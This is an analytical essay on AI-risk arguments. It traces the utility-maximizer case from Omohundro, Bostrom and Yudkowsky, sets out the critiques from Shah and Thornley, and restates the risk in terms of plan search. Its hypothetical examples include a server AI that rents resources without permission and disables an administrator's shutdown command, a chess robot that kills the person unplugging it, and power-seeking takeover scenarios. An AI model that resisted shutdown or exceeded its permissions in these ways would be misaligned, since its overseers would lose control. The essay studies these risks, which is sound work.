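# Restating AI Risk Arguments in Terms of Planning Rather Than Utility Maximization

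## What was the utility-maximizer argument, and what would it mean to restate it?

According to the utility-maximizer argument, highly capable AI would, by default, be catastrophic for humans. The argument rests on the idea from economics that an agent whose choices are consistent behaves as though it scored every outcome on a single numerical scale and always took the action with the highest expected score. Such an agent is a utility maximizer. If advanced AI systems are utility maximizers whose scales leave out most of what people need, they have reason to gather resources and prevent their own shutdown, at human expense. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied the main parts in work from roughly 2007 to 2017.

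Critics later attacked the picture of AI as a maximizer, and defenders answered that it had only been a simplification. Their restated argument is that the danger comes from any capable search for plans that bring about outcomes that are hard to achieve, whether or not the searching system maximizes anything. How much this differs from the original argument depends on how the original used the assumption that AI is a maximizer.

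### Expected utility

An action's expected utility is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s), where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, P(s) is the probability the agent gives to s, and U(a, s) is the score of what happens if the agent does a in that state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker scores getting wet at 0, staying dry but encumbered at 5, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it yields an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the scores were 2, 4 and 8 instead, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would yield 0.6 × 2 +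 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it would yield 4, so the walker should leave it. The sizes of the gaps between scores therefore matter as well as their order. Doubling every score, or adding a hundred to each, would not change how the actions compare, so the choice of unit and zero point makes no difference.

Contemporary decision theorists mostly treat utility in this sense as a measure of preference. It is not money or pleasure, and an agent can prefer anything, including other people's welfare or more paperclips. The theory also has no special tie to utilitarianism, a view about what people morally ought to value.

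What gives expected utility its standing is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences over gambles, where a gamble is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms, which the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out along these lines:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. It never simply fails to compare.
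- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then the agent will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then A combined with some chance of a third prospect is better than B combined with the same chance of that same prospect.

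An agent that meets all four conditions chooses exactly as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, a reference entry on the forum that hosted much of this debate, gives the same result. The theorem doesn't specify what the agent values. It also doesn't require the agent to do any arithmetic, since it covers only which choices the agent makes and not how it makes them.

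The utility maximizer was the standard model of an ideal agent before anyone used it to argue that AI could be dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces the model from Daniel Bernoulli's work on utility in 1738, through von Neumann and Morgenstern, to the early decades of AI. The field then settled on rationality as its notion of intelligence, so that a machine is intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives.

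### Money pumps

The theorem is conditional, so somebody who wants to apply it to AI needs a reason to think that real systems will meet the axioms. The usual reason is that an agent which violates them can lose something for nothing. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, illustrates this with a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. These preferences run in a circle and so violate transitivity. Let a trader charge one cent per swap:

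1. The customer holds a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a cent to exchange it for pineapple.
2. The customer prefers onion to pineapple and pays a cent for that exchange.
3. The customer prefers mushroom to onion and pays a cent for that one too.

The customer now has the original slice back and is three cents poorer. The trader can start again, and after a hundred rounds the customer has lost three dollars. (In Yudkowsky's version only one swap costs a penny, but the customer still loses money every round.) Decision theorists call this a money pump. They call the customer's behavior a dominated strategy, meaning that another available option, here keeping the slice and the money, is strictly better by the customer's own preferences. An agent can also lose this way without anyone exploiting it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, describes an agent that prefers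 Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles.

A subtler money pump exploits violations of independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Many also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences. The first requires U($1m) > 0.9 U($5m) + 0.1 U($0). Halving both sides and adding 0.5 U($0) to each shows that the 50% chance of $1 million has higher expected utility than the 45% chance of $5 million, which contradicts the second preference.

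Yudkowsky uses an imaginary switch to show how the inconsistency can lose a person money. The switch starts at "$1 million for certain" and can move to "90% chance of $5 million". A coin toss will decide whether the person gets what the switch is set to or nothing. Before the toss, the person is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to the larger prize. If they win the toss, they are choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and they pay another penny to move the switch back. They are then two cents poorer than if they had left it alone.

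The coherence argument, drawn from cases like these, is that an agent whose choices cannot lead it into such losses must act as if it maximized expected utility. Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive demonstrations and leaves the real proofs to harder results such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But he replies that a powerful machine's remaining mistakes may be too subtle for people to spot, so that it will look coherent to them.

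Omohundro had offered a further reason to expect coherence from machines. Competitors in a market or in nature create pressure to fix only the irrationalities they have already found, but an AI that examines and rewrites its own design would look for every weakness that someone might exploit and remove those worth the effort. He thought this held for neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. Whether any of these arguments succeed is disputed. *There are no coherence theorems* states one objection in its title, and Bales rejects the claim that advanced AI will avoid exploitation.

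### The original argument, step by step

The parts come from several hands, and the authors did not all rely on every one of them. Put together, they make this argument:

1. Highly capable agents avoid exploitation. They do not make series of choices that leave them certainly worse off by their own preferences.
2. An agent that avoids exploitation acts as if it maximized expected utility. Highly capable AI systems will therefore act as utility maximizers.
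3. Most of the utility functions that such a system might have leave out things that humans need.
4. For almost any utility function, a maximizer does better if it has more resources and if it stays in operation.
5. So unless somebody takes special care, the outcome is catastrophic: a capable system takes what people need and stops them from interfering.

Omohundro and Yudkowsky argued that capable AIs would be utility maximizers, and Bales credits them when he states the argument more formally. He separates two versions of its conclusion. An AI might calculate with explicit probabilities and utilities, or it might only act as if it did. He settles for the weaker "as if" version because it is enough to predict behavior.

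The premise about omitted needs draws on what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the orthogonality thesis. According to this thesis, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which an agent can use for any purpose. A superintelligent machine could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis covers only which combinations are possible, but the argument needs a claim about which are likely. Bostrom therefore adds that a machine with a simple goal like this would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The word "most" in the premise depends heavily on that engineering judgment.

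A utility function can lead to harm just by leaving something out. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If a roboticist unplugged the robot, it could win no more games, so it has reason to prevent that, and to stop him permanently if he is likely to keep trying. The robot has this reason even though its utility function contains no hostility to the roboticist, because the function gives no negative weight to murder.

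The chess robot also illustrates the premise about resources and staying on. It could use more computing power for its algorithms and more money for chess books and tutors, so it would gain from breaking into computers and robbing banks. It would resist an engineer who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom's more careful version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better technology and more resources. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both theses to a much larger audience.

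Bostrom's case for self-preservation hardly depends on the agent being a maximizer. It assumes only that the agent has a goal extending some way into the future, and that it can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. His case for unlimited resource acquisition depends much more on maximization, as an example in one of his footnotes shows. Suppose an agent's goal is to make just 32 paperclips. An agent content with having probably made 32 would stop there, but an expected-utility maximizer could use extra resources to keep checking the count. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent goes on checking, and acquiring the means to check, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

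Bostrom did not put much weight on money pumps either. He remarks in the same paper that an agent that does not expect to meet clever bookmakers loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and may save effort. His argument was already partway to the restated version in this respect.

Bostrom and Omohundro also differed in how pessimistic their conclusions were. Bostrom warned that a machine devoted to calculating the decimals of pi might cooperate with people for a time, but would turn on them as soon as it expected to produce more decimals by destroying them. Omohundro thought the net effect of the drives was "likely to be quite negative" unless designers countered them, and he recommended cooperative goals and a legal structure for machines like the one that restrains human sociopaths. Both thought catastrophe would follow if nobody prevented it, but neither claimed that prevention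 was impossible.

### From maximizers to plans

Restating the argument means dropping the first two premises and starting from a claim that seems harder to deny, that a capable AI will be good at finding plans that work. The remaining steps then have to be justified from that claim.

A plan is a sequence of actions that would bring the world closer to a stated result if somebody carried it out. For example, if a company asks an AI to keep its servers online over a weekend, the plan might be to restart a failing database, move traffic to a backup machine and check again every hour. Plan search is any process that generates candidate plans, predicts their results and chooses among them based on those predictions. The process doesn't have to find the best plan or have desires of its own.

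An example with invented numbers shows why this might be enough to cause trouble. Suppose the search finds three plans. In the first, the AI restarts services as they fail, for a predicted uptime of 97%. In the second, it also rents extra machines on the company's account without asking, for 99%. In the third, it does all this and disables the command that an administrator intends to use on Saturday night to shut the servers down for maintenance, for 99.9%. A search that selects the highest predicted uptime returns the third plan, while one that accepts anything above 98% may return the second. Both results occur because the search could find such plans and scored them only on uptime, whether or not the AI minds being switched off.

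The AI's aim in this story is a task goal, which is set by the request and ends or changes with it. Once Monday comes or the company cancels the job, nothing in the AI still favors running the servers. A lasting goal is a preference about the world that stays the same across tasks and extends beyond the current task or training episode. If the AI had a lasting goal of keeping those servers running, we would expect it to affect the AI's behavior in other tasks. For example, the AI might slant its advice if asked a month later whether to scrap the machines, or leave copies of its own scripts where the administrators would not look. A task goal can cause harm over one weekend, but a lasting goal would give the AI a reason to work against the company for months and hide it, which is much closer to the scenario that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

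### Three claims about one system

Someone who calls an AI a maximizer may mean that its behavior can be described as maximizing something, that it contains a maximizing procedure, or that it searches for plans that work. Each claim needs different evidence, and a system can fit any one of these descriptions without being dangerous.

Almost any system can be described as a utility maximizer. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behavior fits some utility function, because one can always write down a function that rates that exact history above every other. For example, a ten-line script that restarts any server that stops responding maximizes the number of unresponsive servers it restarts, but it makes no predictions and will never lock out an administrator.

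The description has more content when we specify beforehand what the agent cares about. Yudkowsky gives the case of a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuses every option above $600,000, with nothing available in between, then he acts as if he had put a price on a life. Any price between those two figures fits his choices, and he may never have let himself think of a number. Even here, the description captures a pattern in his choices but not how he arrives at them.

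A maximizing procedure is a part of the system that actually assigns probabilities and scores, multiplies them, and picks the option with the highest total. A program that chooses among three approved backup machines by expected uptime contains such a procedure, but the program is harmless because all three options are harmless.

Plan search doesn't require a single scale for all outcomes or a rule of choosing the highest score. An AI might draft four plans for getting through the weekend, predict how each would go, and carry out the first that looked good enough. Given the same four plans on another weekend, it might pick a different one, and its choices over a year might contain cycles that a trader could exploit. It could still find and carry out the plan to disable the shutdown command. So a proof that an AI violates transitivity would count against the original argument's claim that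 it acts as a coherent maximizer, but not against its ability to find such plans. Conversely, showing that some utility function fits its behavior would not be evidence that it plans.

The phrase "consequentialist planning" blurs these distinctions because the literature uses it in two senses. Sometimes it means plan search alone, the selection of actions by their predicted results, and sometimes it means plan search in the service of lasting goals. (Neither sense refers to consequentialism in ethics.) It is easy to argue that capable AI will be consequentialist in the first sense, because a system that could not compare actions by their results would do badly at hard tasks. The server AI already plans this way on its first weekend. But to conclude that the same AI will still be defending the servers after the company has decided to scrap them, we need a further premise about where lasting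 goals come from.

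## Why did critics reject the utility-maximizer version, and what do defenders put in its place?

The two strongest criticisms of the original argument both concern its second premise, that an agent which avoids exploitation acts as if it maximized expected utility. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that every possible agent maximizes some utility function, so the premise doesn't help predict how an AI will behave. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the premise lacks support, because an agent can avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility. In a long written debate in 2021, Yudkowsky described the danger in terms of search, which makes it possible to state the argument without that premise.

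### A robot that only twitches

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah accepts Yudkowsky's argument that powerful agents will look coherent to us, even if they keep a few mistakes that aren't worth fixing. But he denies that coherence makes them dangerous. The maximizers that people worry about are goal-directed, meaning roughly that they keep steering toward particular outcomes, and an agent can be coherent without doing that.

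His proof is a recipe for writing a utility function that fits any agent whatsoever. Let a history h be everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let a policy be a rule that gives the agent's next action after each history. For any policy, define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the most that anything can score.

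By this construction, a robot whose arm twitches once a second, whatever happens around it, is a perfect utility maximizer. Its policy is to twitch after every history h, so U(h, twitch) = 1 and U(h, anything else) = 0. The robot scores 60 in a minute, and would have scored 50 if it had spent ten of those seconds doing something useful.

The recipe needs a small change when another action would give the robot more time. Suppose its battery lasts 100 seconds, and ten seconds of recharging would add another 200. Under the formula above, a robot that recharged would score 90 + 200 = 290, while one that only twitched would score 100 and so would not be maximizing. The fix is to award the point only if every action so far has been a twitch. A robot that stops to recharge then scores nothing from that moment on, so it gets at most 90, and a robot that only twitches gets the highest score, 100.

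Suppose an engineer walks over to unplug the robot. According to the original argument, almost any maximizer does better if it stays in operation, so we should expect some resistance, but the robot only twitches. We could use the same recipe to write a utility function for a robot that fights the engineer off, and another for a robot that hands him the plug. All three robots maximize expected utility, so learning that a robot is a maximizer gives us no reason to expect one reaction over the others. We can predict its reaction only if we add some claim about what its utility function is about.

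The money-pump argument has the same gap. The customer who pays three cents to end up with the original slice of mushroom pizza has lost something only if the slice at the end counts as the same outcome as the slice at the start. If utility attaches to whole histories, "mushroom after three swaps" and "mushroom after no swaps" are different outcomes, and the customer may enjoy swapping. We can call the customer irrational only if we already assume that they care about pizza and money and not about the sequence of trades. Shah adds that most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern gambles. In a world without chance, little remains except transitivity, which is also easy to satisfy if utility attaches to whole histories.

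*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes Shah's objection that maximizing a utility function doesn't imply goal-directedness, because any behavior maximizes some utility function but not all behavior is goal-directed. It accepts the objection as technically sound but holds that Shah misses a connection between utility maximization and goal-directedness. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) finds Shah broadly correct but considers the issue more complicated than he allowed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against him, but she defends only a pressure toward goal-directedness, not a proof of it.

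The most convincing case for such a pressure comes from training. Developers grade AI systems on results, and a system that ran in circles would get poor grades, so training should remove any preference for circular histories. Most arbitrary policies are also impossible to build, because storing a separate response for every long history would take more storage than the universe could supply. This doesn't rule out the twitching robot, whose program is very short. Both arguments seem right, but making them means granting Shah's point, because the conclusion then rests on what developers train AI to do rather than on the theorem. Shah was attacking only the claim that intelligence by itself makes a system goal-directed, which he had distinguished from the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems.

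### The egg and the wedding album

Shah accepted the coherence theorems but argued that they are empty. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, found that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent which can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links utility maximization to four axioms but doesn't address exploitation. Leonard Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, doesn't address it either. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

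Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had cited as one of the harder results behind his examples, comes closer because it connects undominated policies with maximizing expected utility. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will follow a dominated policy.

Completeness says that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can also lack a preference in another way, which he calls a preferential gap. We can distinguish a gap from indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when we add a dollar to the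 egg. Completeness rules such gaps out, and it doesn't follow merely from the fact that an agent offered two things has to take one.

There is a money pump aimed at agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar. It prefers this to the egg alone, but has a preference gap between the album and each of these two options.

1. A trader offers the album in exchange for the egg and the dollar. The agent doesn't prefer what it has, so it may accept.
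2. The trader then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent doesn't prefer the album, so it may accept again.

The agent now has the egg without the dollar, which is strictly worse than what it started with. But its preferences didn't force it to make both trades. Under Thornley's decision rule, the agent should never choose an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. When the trader makes the second offer, the agent has already given up the egg and the dollar together, so the rule forbids trading for the egg alone, and the agent keeps the album. Keeping the album doesn't go against its preferences, because it had none between the album and the egg.

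Thornley argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from the last trade to the first. Suppose the agent has turned down W, and the rule now forbids X because X is worse than W, leaving only Y, which is worse than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than W. An agent that foresaw this would have kept W, because both remaining options are worse.

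The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book in 2022 with money pumps for each of the other axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Those arguments no longer hold if agents can have gaps in their preferences.

In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader objected that nobody had claimed that powerful AI must be perfectly coherent, since an AI might violate the axioms in some tiny matter that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was attacking the weaker claim that every agent that isn't a maximizer would choose a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Another reader made a more worrying point. An agent that follows the rule remembers what it has turned down, and the longer it runs, the more its memory determines its choices, so it could come to look from the outside like an agent with complete preferences.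 Thornley called this kind of worry a great point and said he was still working out his view of it. Another complaint was that the rule requires memory, which takes resources, and covers only agents that can refuse a trade.

Thornley's argument seems to succeed against the claim of proof, but it has less force against the prediction of danger. Readers suggested that a capable AI could end up with gaps in its preferences because comparing everything might take too much computation, because it might copy the gaps that people have, or because its developers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. None of these stops an AI from planning. The server AI from the earlier example might have no view on how much uptime would justify breaching a customer's privacy, and still disable the shutdown command because it strictly prefers 99.9% uptime to 97%.

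### Searching for inputs with high-scoring results

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated Yudkowsky in September 2021 on a Discord server run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares moderated. Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looked very difficult but was more hopeful about the systems that would come before it. In a note attached to the published transcript, Yudkowsky asked readers to describe his statements only as replies and not to present any of them as his main idea, because what he argues depends on where the other person is stuck.

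Ngo asked whether people might build AIs that understand the world far better than humans do but are much less agentic. Yudkowsky replied that this would surprise him, because the problems he had in mind looked to him like search problems. He later described the dangerous thing as a search for states that score highly when "fed into an input-result function and then a result-scoring function". He said he chose this abstract wording because his usual terms confused people.

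The system looks for an input x such that s(r(x)) is high, where r(x) is the predicted result of x and s scores results. In the server example, x is one of the three weekend plans, r(x) is the predicted uptime under that plan, and s gives higher uptime a higher score. Because the formula describes plan search, x only needs to be good enough, and s may change completely from one task to the next.

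Ngo then asked for the closest thing to this in people. Yudkowsky replied that humans contain fragments of consequentialism, and that what they do works "only insofar as they shadow consequentialism". He argued that a person can get food in very different environments, so something inside them, whatever else it does, must be finding the movements that lead to food. He said the same of a cat catching mice. Ngo pointed out that the cat's visual cortex seems to recognize patterns rather than search for anything. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that no animal is only a visual cortex. He also granted that one might find few places in the cat's brain where a search is going on, because many of its habits come from earlier failures that gradually adjusted the brain.

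The concession about the cat makes the claim harder to test. If a search can be spread over an animal's whole past, then the lack of a planning procedure in a trained AI is no evidence against search, because the search may have happened during training. But a habit that training selected for its results may fail as soon as circumstances change, whereas a system that can predict the results of new plans has some chance of finding a way around the change.

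#### The comparison with heat engines

Yudkowsky compared his critics to somebody who asks why their engine should obey the laws of thermodynamics when it isn't a Carnot engine from the physics textbook. A Carnot engine is an idealized engine that turns heat into work with no avoidable waste. Its efficiency is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, so an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half the heat it absorbs into work. Nobody has built a Carnot engine, but the limit applies to every steam and diesel engine, however different its design.

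In this comparison, the utility maximizer is the Carnot engine, and people, cats and future AIs are real engines. Yudkowsky complained that the best exercises for seeing the problem need an expected-utility framework. One exercise is to design an agent that lets its operators press a shutdown button but doesn't try to make them press it. He said that people who watch each attempt fail then decide to build an agent that is good at optimizing but has no explicit utilities, as if the utilities had caused the failures. He compared this to talking someone out of one perpetual motion machine only to have them come back with a more complicated one.

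The comparison explains what Yudkowsky believes but gives little support for it. Physicists can derive a limit that applies to every heat engine. The coherence theorems were the obvious candidates for a similar law about minds, but Shah's recipe shows that they don't exclude even the twitching robot unless we add assumptions about its preferences. So no known law rules out an agent without explicit utilities, though a critic who proposes one may still be mistaken.

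In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky considered speaking of "navigating a path through time" instead. He called this a step down from consequentialism, which was itself a step down from expected utility, and warned that something is lost when we throw away the more technical concept. He also said he sees expected utility wherever something weights possible paths through time differently when it plans, whether or not anyone is thinking in numbers. So he had changed his wording but still held up the maximizer as an ideal.

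### Three versions of the restated argument

The replies in the dialogue support more than one argument, and people who discuss "the restated argument" often mean different ones. In one version, the danger comes from the plans. In another, it comes from the kind of thinking that makes a system capable, and in a third, from agents that plan and understand their own situation.

The plan version goes like this:

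1. To bring about a sufficiently hard outcome, a plan has to overcome many obstacles, including people who might interfere.
2. Many of the plans that would succeed do so by gathering resources, deceiving people or disabling whatever stands in the way.
3. A search strong enough to find successful plans will tend to return plans with such steps, unless something in the selection excludes them.
4. Somebody carries out the plan, or connects the search to machinery that does.
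5. So by default the result is dangerous, even if the system that found the plan wants nothing.

Yudkowsky tried to convey this with an imaginary time machine that is not a mind. It malfunctions so that whatever it outputs leads to more paperclips later. If building tiny machines that kill the programmers would produce more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and the time machine's output can reflect it without any thought or motive. Ngo suggested a safer case, a planner that considers only hypothetical situations and writes down what would work in them. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner would be somewhat less dangerous, but replied that if we gave it the real world as its hypothetical, it would become the dangerous kind without acquiring any new motive. When Soares pointed out that describing plans still differs from executing them, Yudkowsky agreed but said the planner was only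 one line of code away from executing them too.

He also replied that the danger lies in how hard the system has to work to find the plan. A one-line program that prints an instruction for Ngo to save the world is safe but useless. The argument depends mostly on its premise about which plans succeed, and plans drawn at random from the successful ones might not be harmful.

The cognition version makes a claim about what training produces:

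1. Hard tasks break down into many smaller problems of different kinds.
2. Training tends to find general problem-solving patterns that work on all of these before it finds a separate solution for each.
3. The same patterns also work on other problems, including how to influence people and get around restrictions.
4. A system trained to be very good at hard tasks is therefore close to one that could and would seek power, even if nobody trained it for that.
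5. So by default, making systems more capable makes them dangerous.

Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Someone could do this in principle, but the first good driver of red cars that training finds will probably drive blue cars as well. Similarly, natural selection never rewarded humans for building nuclear reactors, but it did reward them for chipping stone handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting abilities were enough to build reactors. Ngo summarized him as holding that an AI which solves such tasks will *need* a very general search. Yudkowsky corrected the wording, because he thinks very little is necessary across all possible designs and his claim was about the systems people are likely to build first.

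The car comparison supports the premise that abilities carry over, but not the "and would" in the fourth premise. A driver who could handle a blue car may never have a reason to get into one. Similarly, we would need to know what gives the system its aims before expecting it to seek power.

The agent version is the most cautious, and Joseph Carlsmith gave it its fullest statement in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. And those models represent fairly accurately what they would gain by having power over people and their surroundings. His premises concern the period up to 2070, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the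 ones before it are true:

1. People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
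6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%. Neither the three properties nor the six premises mention a utility function. An agent can have all three properties even if its preferences contain gaps or cycles, so Thornley's objection doesn't apply. Shah's doesn't either, because a robot that only twitches doesn't make plans. But in the agent version, the conclusion no longer appears to follow from the nature of intelligence, because it depends on what companies choose to build and how well their training works.

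The same evidence can count for one version and against another. Suppose an AI writes excellent plans for taking over a company whenever someone asks for one, but never takes a step its users haven't requested. On the plan version, the danger would come from its users, or from anyone who followed the plans without understanding them. On the agent version, we would have little to fear from the AI itself. The case would be some evidence against the cognition version, since the AI would have the general ability without the tendency that is supposed to come with it.

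### Wanting as behavior

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they use the word "wanting" and judge it by behavior. A chess program may feel nothing, but it protects its queen, sets traps and keeps finding new routes to checkmate when its opponent blocks the old ones. It behaves as though it wants to win, and its opponent has to deal with that behavior. They argue that training AI to succeed at many difficult tasks will produce this sort of behavior more generally, because persistence and finding ways around obstacles help with almost any task.

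This is close to the cognition version, but it avoids a dispute about machine consciousness that would not help predict what an AI will do. It is also testable, unlike Shah's utility functions, because we can name the result beforehand, add new obstacles, and see whether the system still reaches it. The twitching robot would fail this test for every result except twitching.

But the word "want" doesn't specify how long this behavior lasts. The chess program pursues checkmate until the game ends and does nothing about chess afterward. By the book's standard it wants to win, but in the terms used here it has only a task goal. The book's conclusion that such systems would destroy humanity requires their wants to extend much further, and persistence within a task doesn't establish that.

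### Ngo's reply

Ngo argued in the dialogue that an AI can understand the world well without having much agency, by which he meant roughly having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. He thought that AIs would be strongly superhuman at understanding the world before they were strongly superhuman at seeking power, and that people could use them in the meantime to make progress on alignment.

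His main reason was that humans are a misleading example. Ngo argued that human brains evolved in harsh surroundings, in groups that rewarded power, and under what he called the genomic bottleneck, which means each person has to learn from scratch most of what their parents knew. These conditions all favored agency but did almost nothing to favor scientific ability. So an AI as good as Einstein at science might be considerably easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but was hardly agentic.

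Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorized an enormous number of shallow patterns, and that he didn't expect this to reach general intelligence. He conceded that a system that was superhuman at proving formal theorems without being agentic seemed quite possible, and easier to build. But he thought theorems wouldn't be enough. The first people to build very powerful AI would, in his view, have to use it for something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and he couldn't think of any way a proof would accomplish that. He replied that science is harder to separate from agency, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments. Designing an experiment is already a search for a setup with particular consequences.

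So part of their disagreement was about which tasks matter. Someone who doesn't accept that a drastic act is necessary can find Yudkowsky's concessions more reassuring than he did. Ngo also thought that the ability to reason about changing the world comes in degrees. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days and very good at them, but that forgets what it is doing when it runs for a month, because nothing in its training rewarded a long memory.

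In the follow-up conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo raised a more general doubt. Yudkowsky had written for years about AI becoming powerful by repeatedly improving itself, but deep learning then produced powerful systems without that process, largely through more computing power. Ngo suggested that reasoning from consequentialism might likewise be correct as an abstraction but less important than other things that happen first. Yudkowsky replied that his earlier arguments had not been false, but were about something that turned out not to come first. Ngo answered that the argument for extinction must then also assume that nothing else will get in the way and make the abstraction much less relevant. This seems fair, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, it isn't a reason to expect good news, since surprises can be bad as well as good.

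Several kinds of evidence would help decide between them, including how well AIs handle tasks longer than those they were trained on. Yudkowsky mentioned a language model called Transformer-XL, which he recalled was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (word fragments) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by this tenfold increase. He said a hundredfold increase would surprise him a little, while Yudkowsky said it wouldn't surprise him. For an AI trained on ten-hour projects, a tenfold increase would mean about four days of coherent work, and a hundredfold increase about six weeks. If systems trained only on short tasks could regularly work coherently for six weeks, Ngo's forgetful scientist would look much less likely.

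A more direct test would measure the gap between the ability to answer questions and the ability to pursue goals. Researchers could take two models that are equally good at science, one trained only to answer questions and the other to act in the world, and compare how well they pursue an assigned goal over many steps. They could then measure how much extra training the question-answerer needs to catch up. If a few hundred examples were enough, the two abilities would be as close as Yudkowsky supposed. If it needed nearly as much training as the other model had received, the result would favor Ngo.

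Ngo proposed measuring how much extra reward an AI that designs tiny machines would get from starting to model people, compared with getting better at the engineering. If it would gain almost nothing, training would give it little incentive to learn about people. Yudkowsky objected that humans developed nuclear power without being rewarded for it. The measure would miss abilities that arise as by-products, so researchers would have to test for those separately, with tasks unlike anything in the training. They would also have to observe what the system does when it has been given no aim, because testing how well it pursues the aims it is given doesn't show whether it has any of its own.

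## Can a plan be dangerous when the process that found it has no goals?

In the plan version of the restated argument, the danger comes from the plans that succeed at hard tasks, so it shouldn't matter whether the process that finds them has goals, or even a mind. If this is right, we can't make a powerful AI safe just by making sure it wants nothing, or by having it write its plans down for people to carry out.

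### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines an Outcome Pump, a predecessor of the mindless time machine in his debate with Ngo. The pump resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If someone sets it to accept only heads and then tosses a coin, they will see heads. The pump can't break the laws of physics, and if the requested outcome is too unlikely, the pump fails before the outcome happens.

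The user can also give each outcome its own chance of causing a reset. If an outcome has probability p and causes a reset with probability r, the user's chance of ending up with it is proportional to p × (1 − r). For a fair coin, a 99% chance of a reset on heads and a 1% chance on tails makes the odds 99 to 1 in favor of tails. Someone who wants as much money as possible from a machine that pays out random amounts could set the reset chance at 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. This makes the $100 payout ten times likelier relative to the $10 payout.

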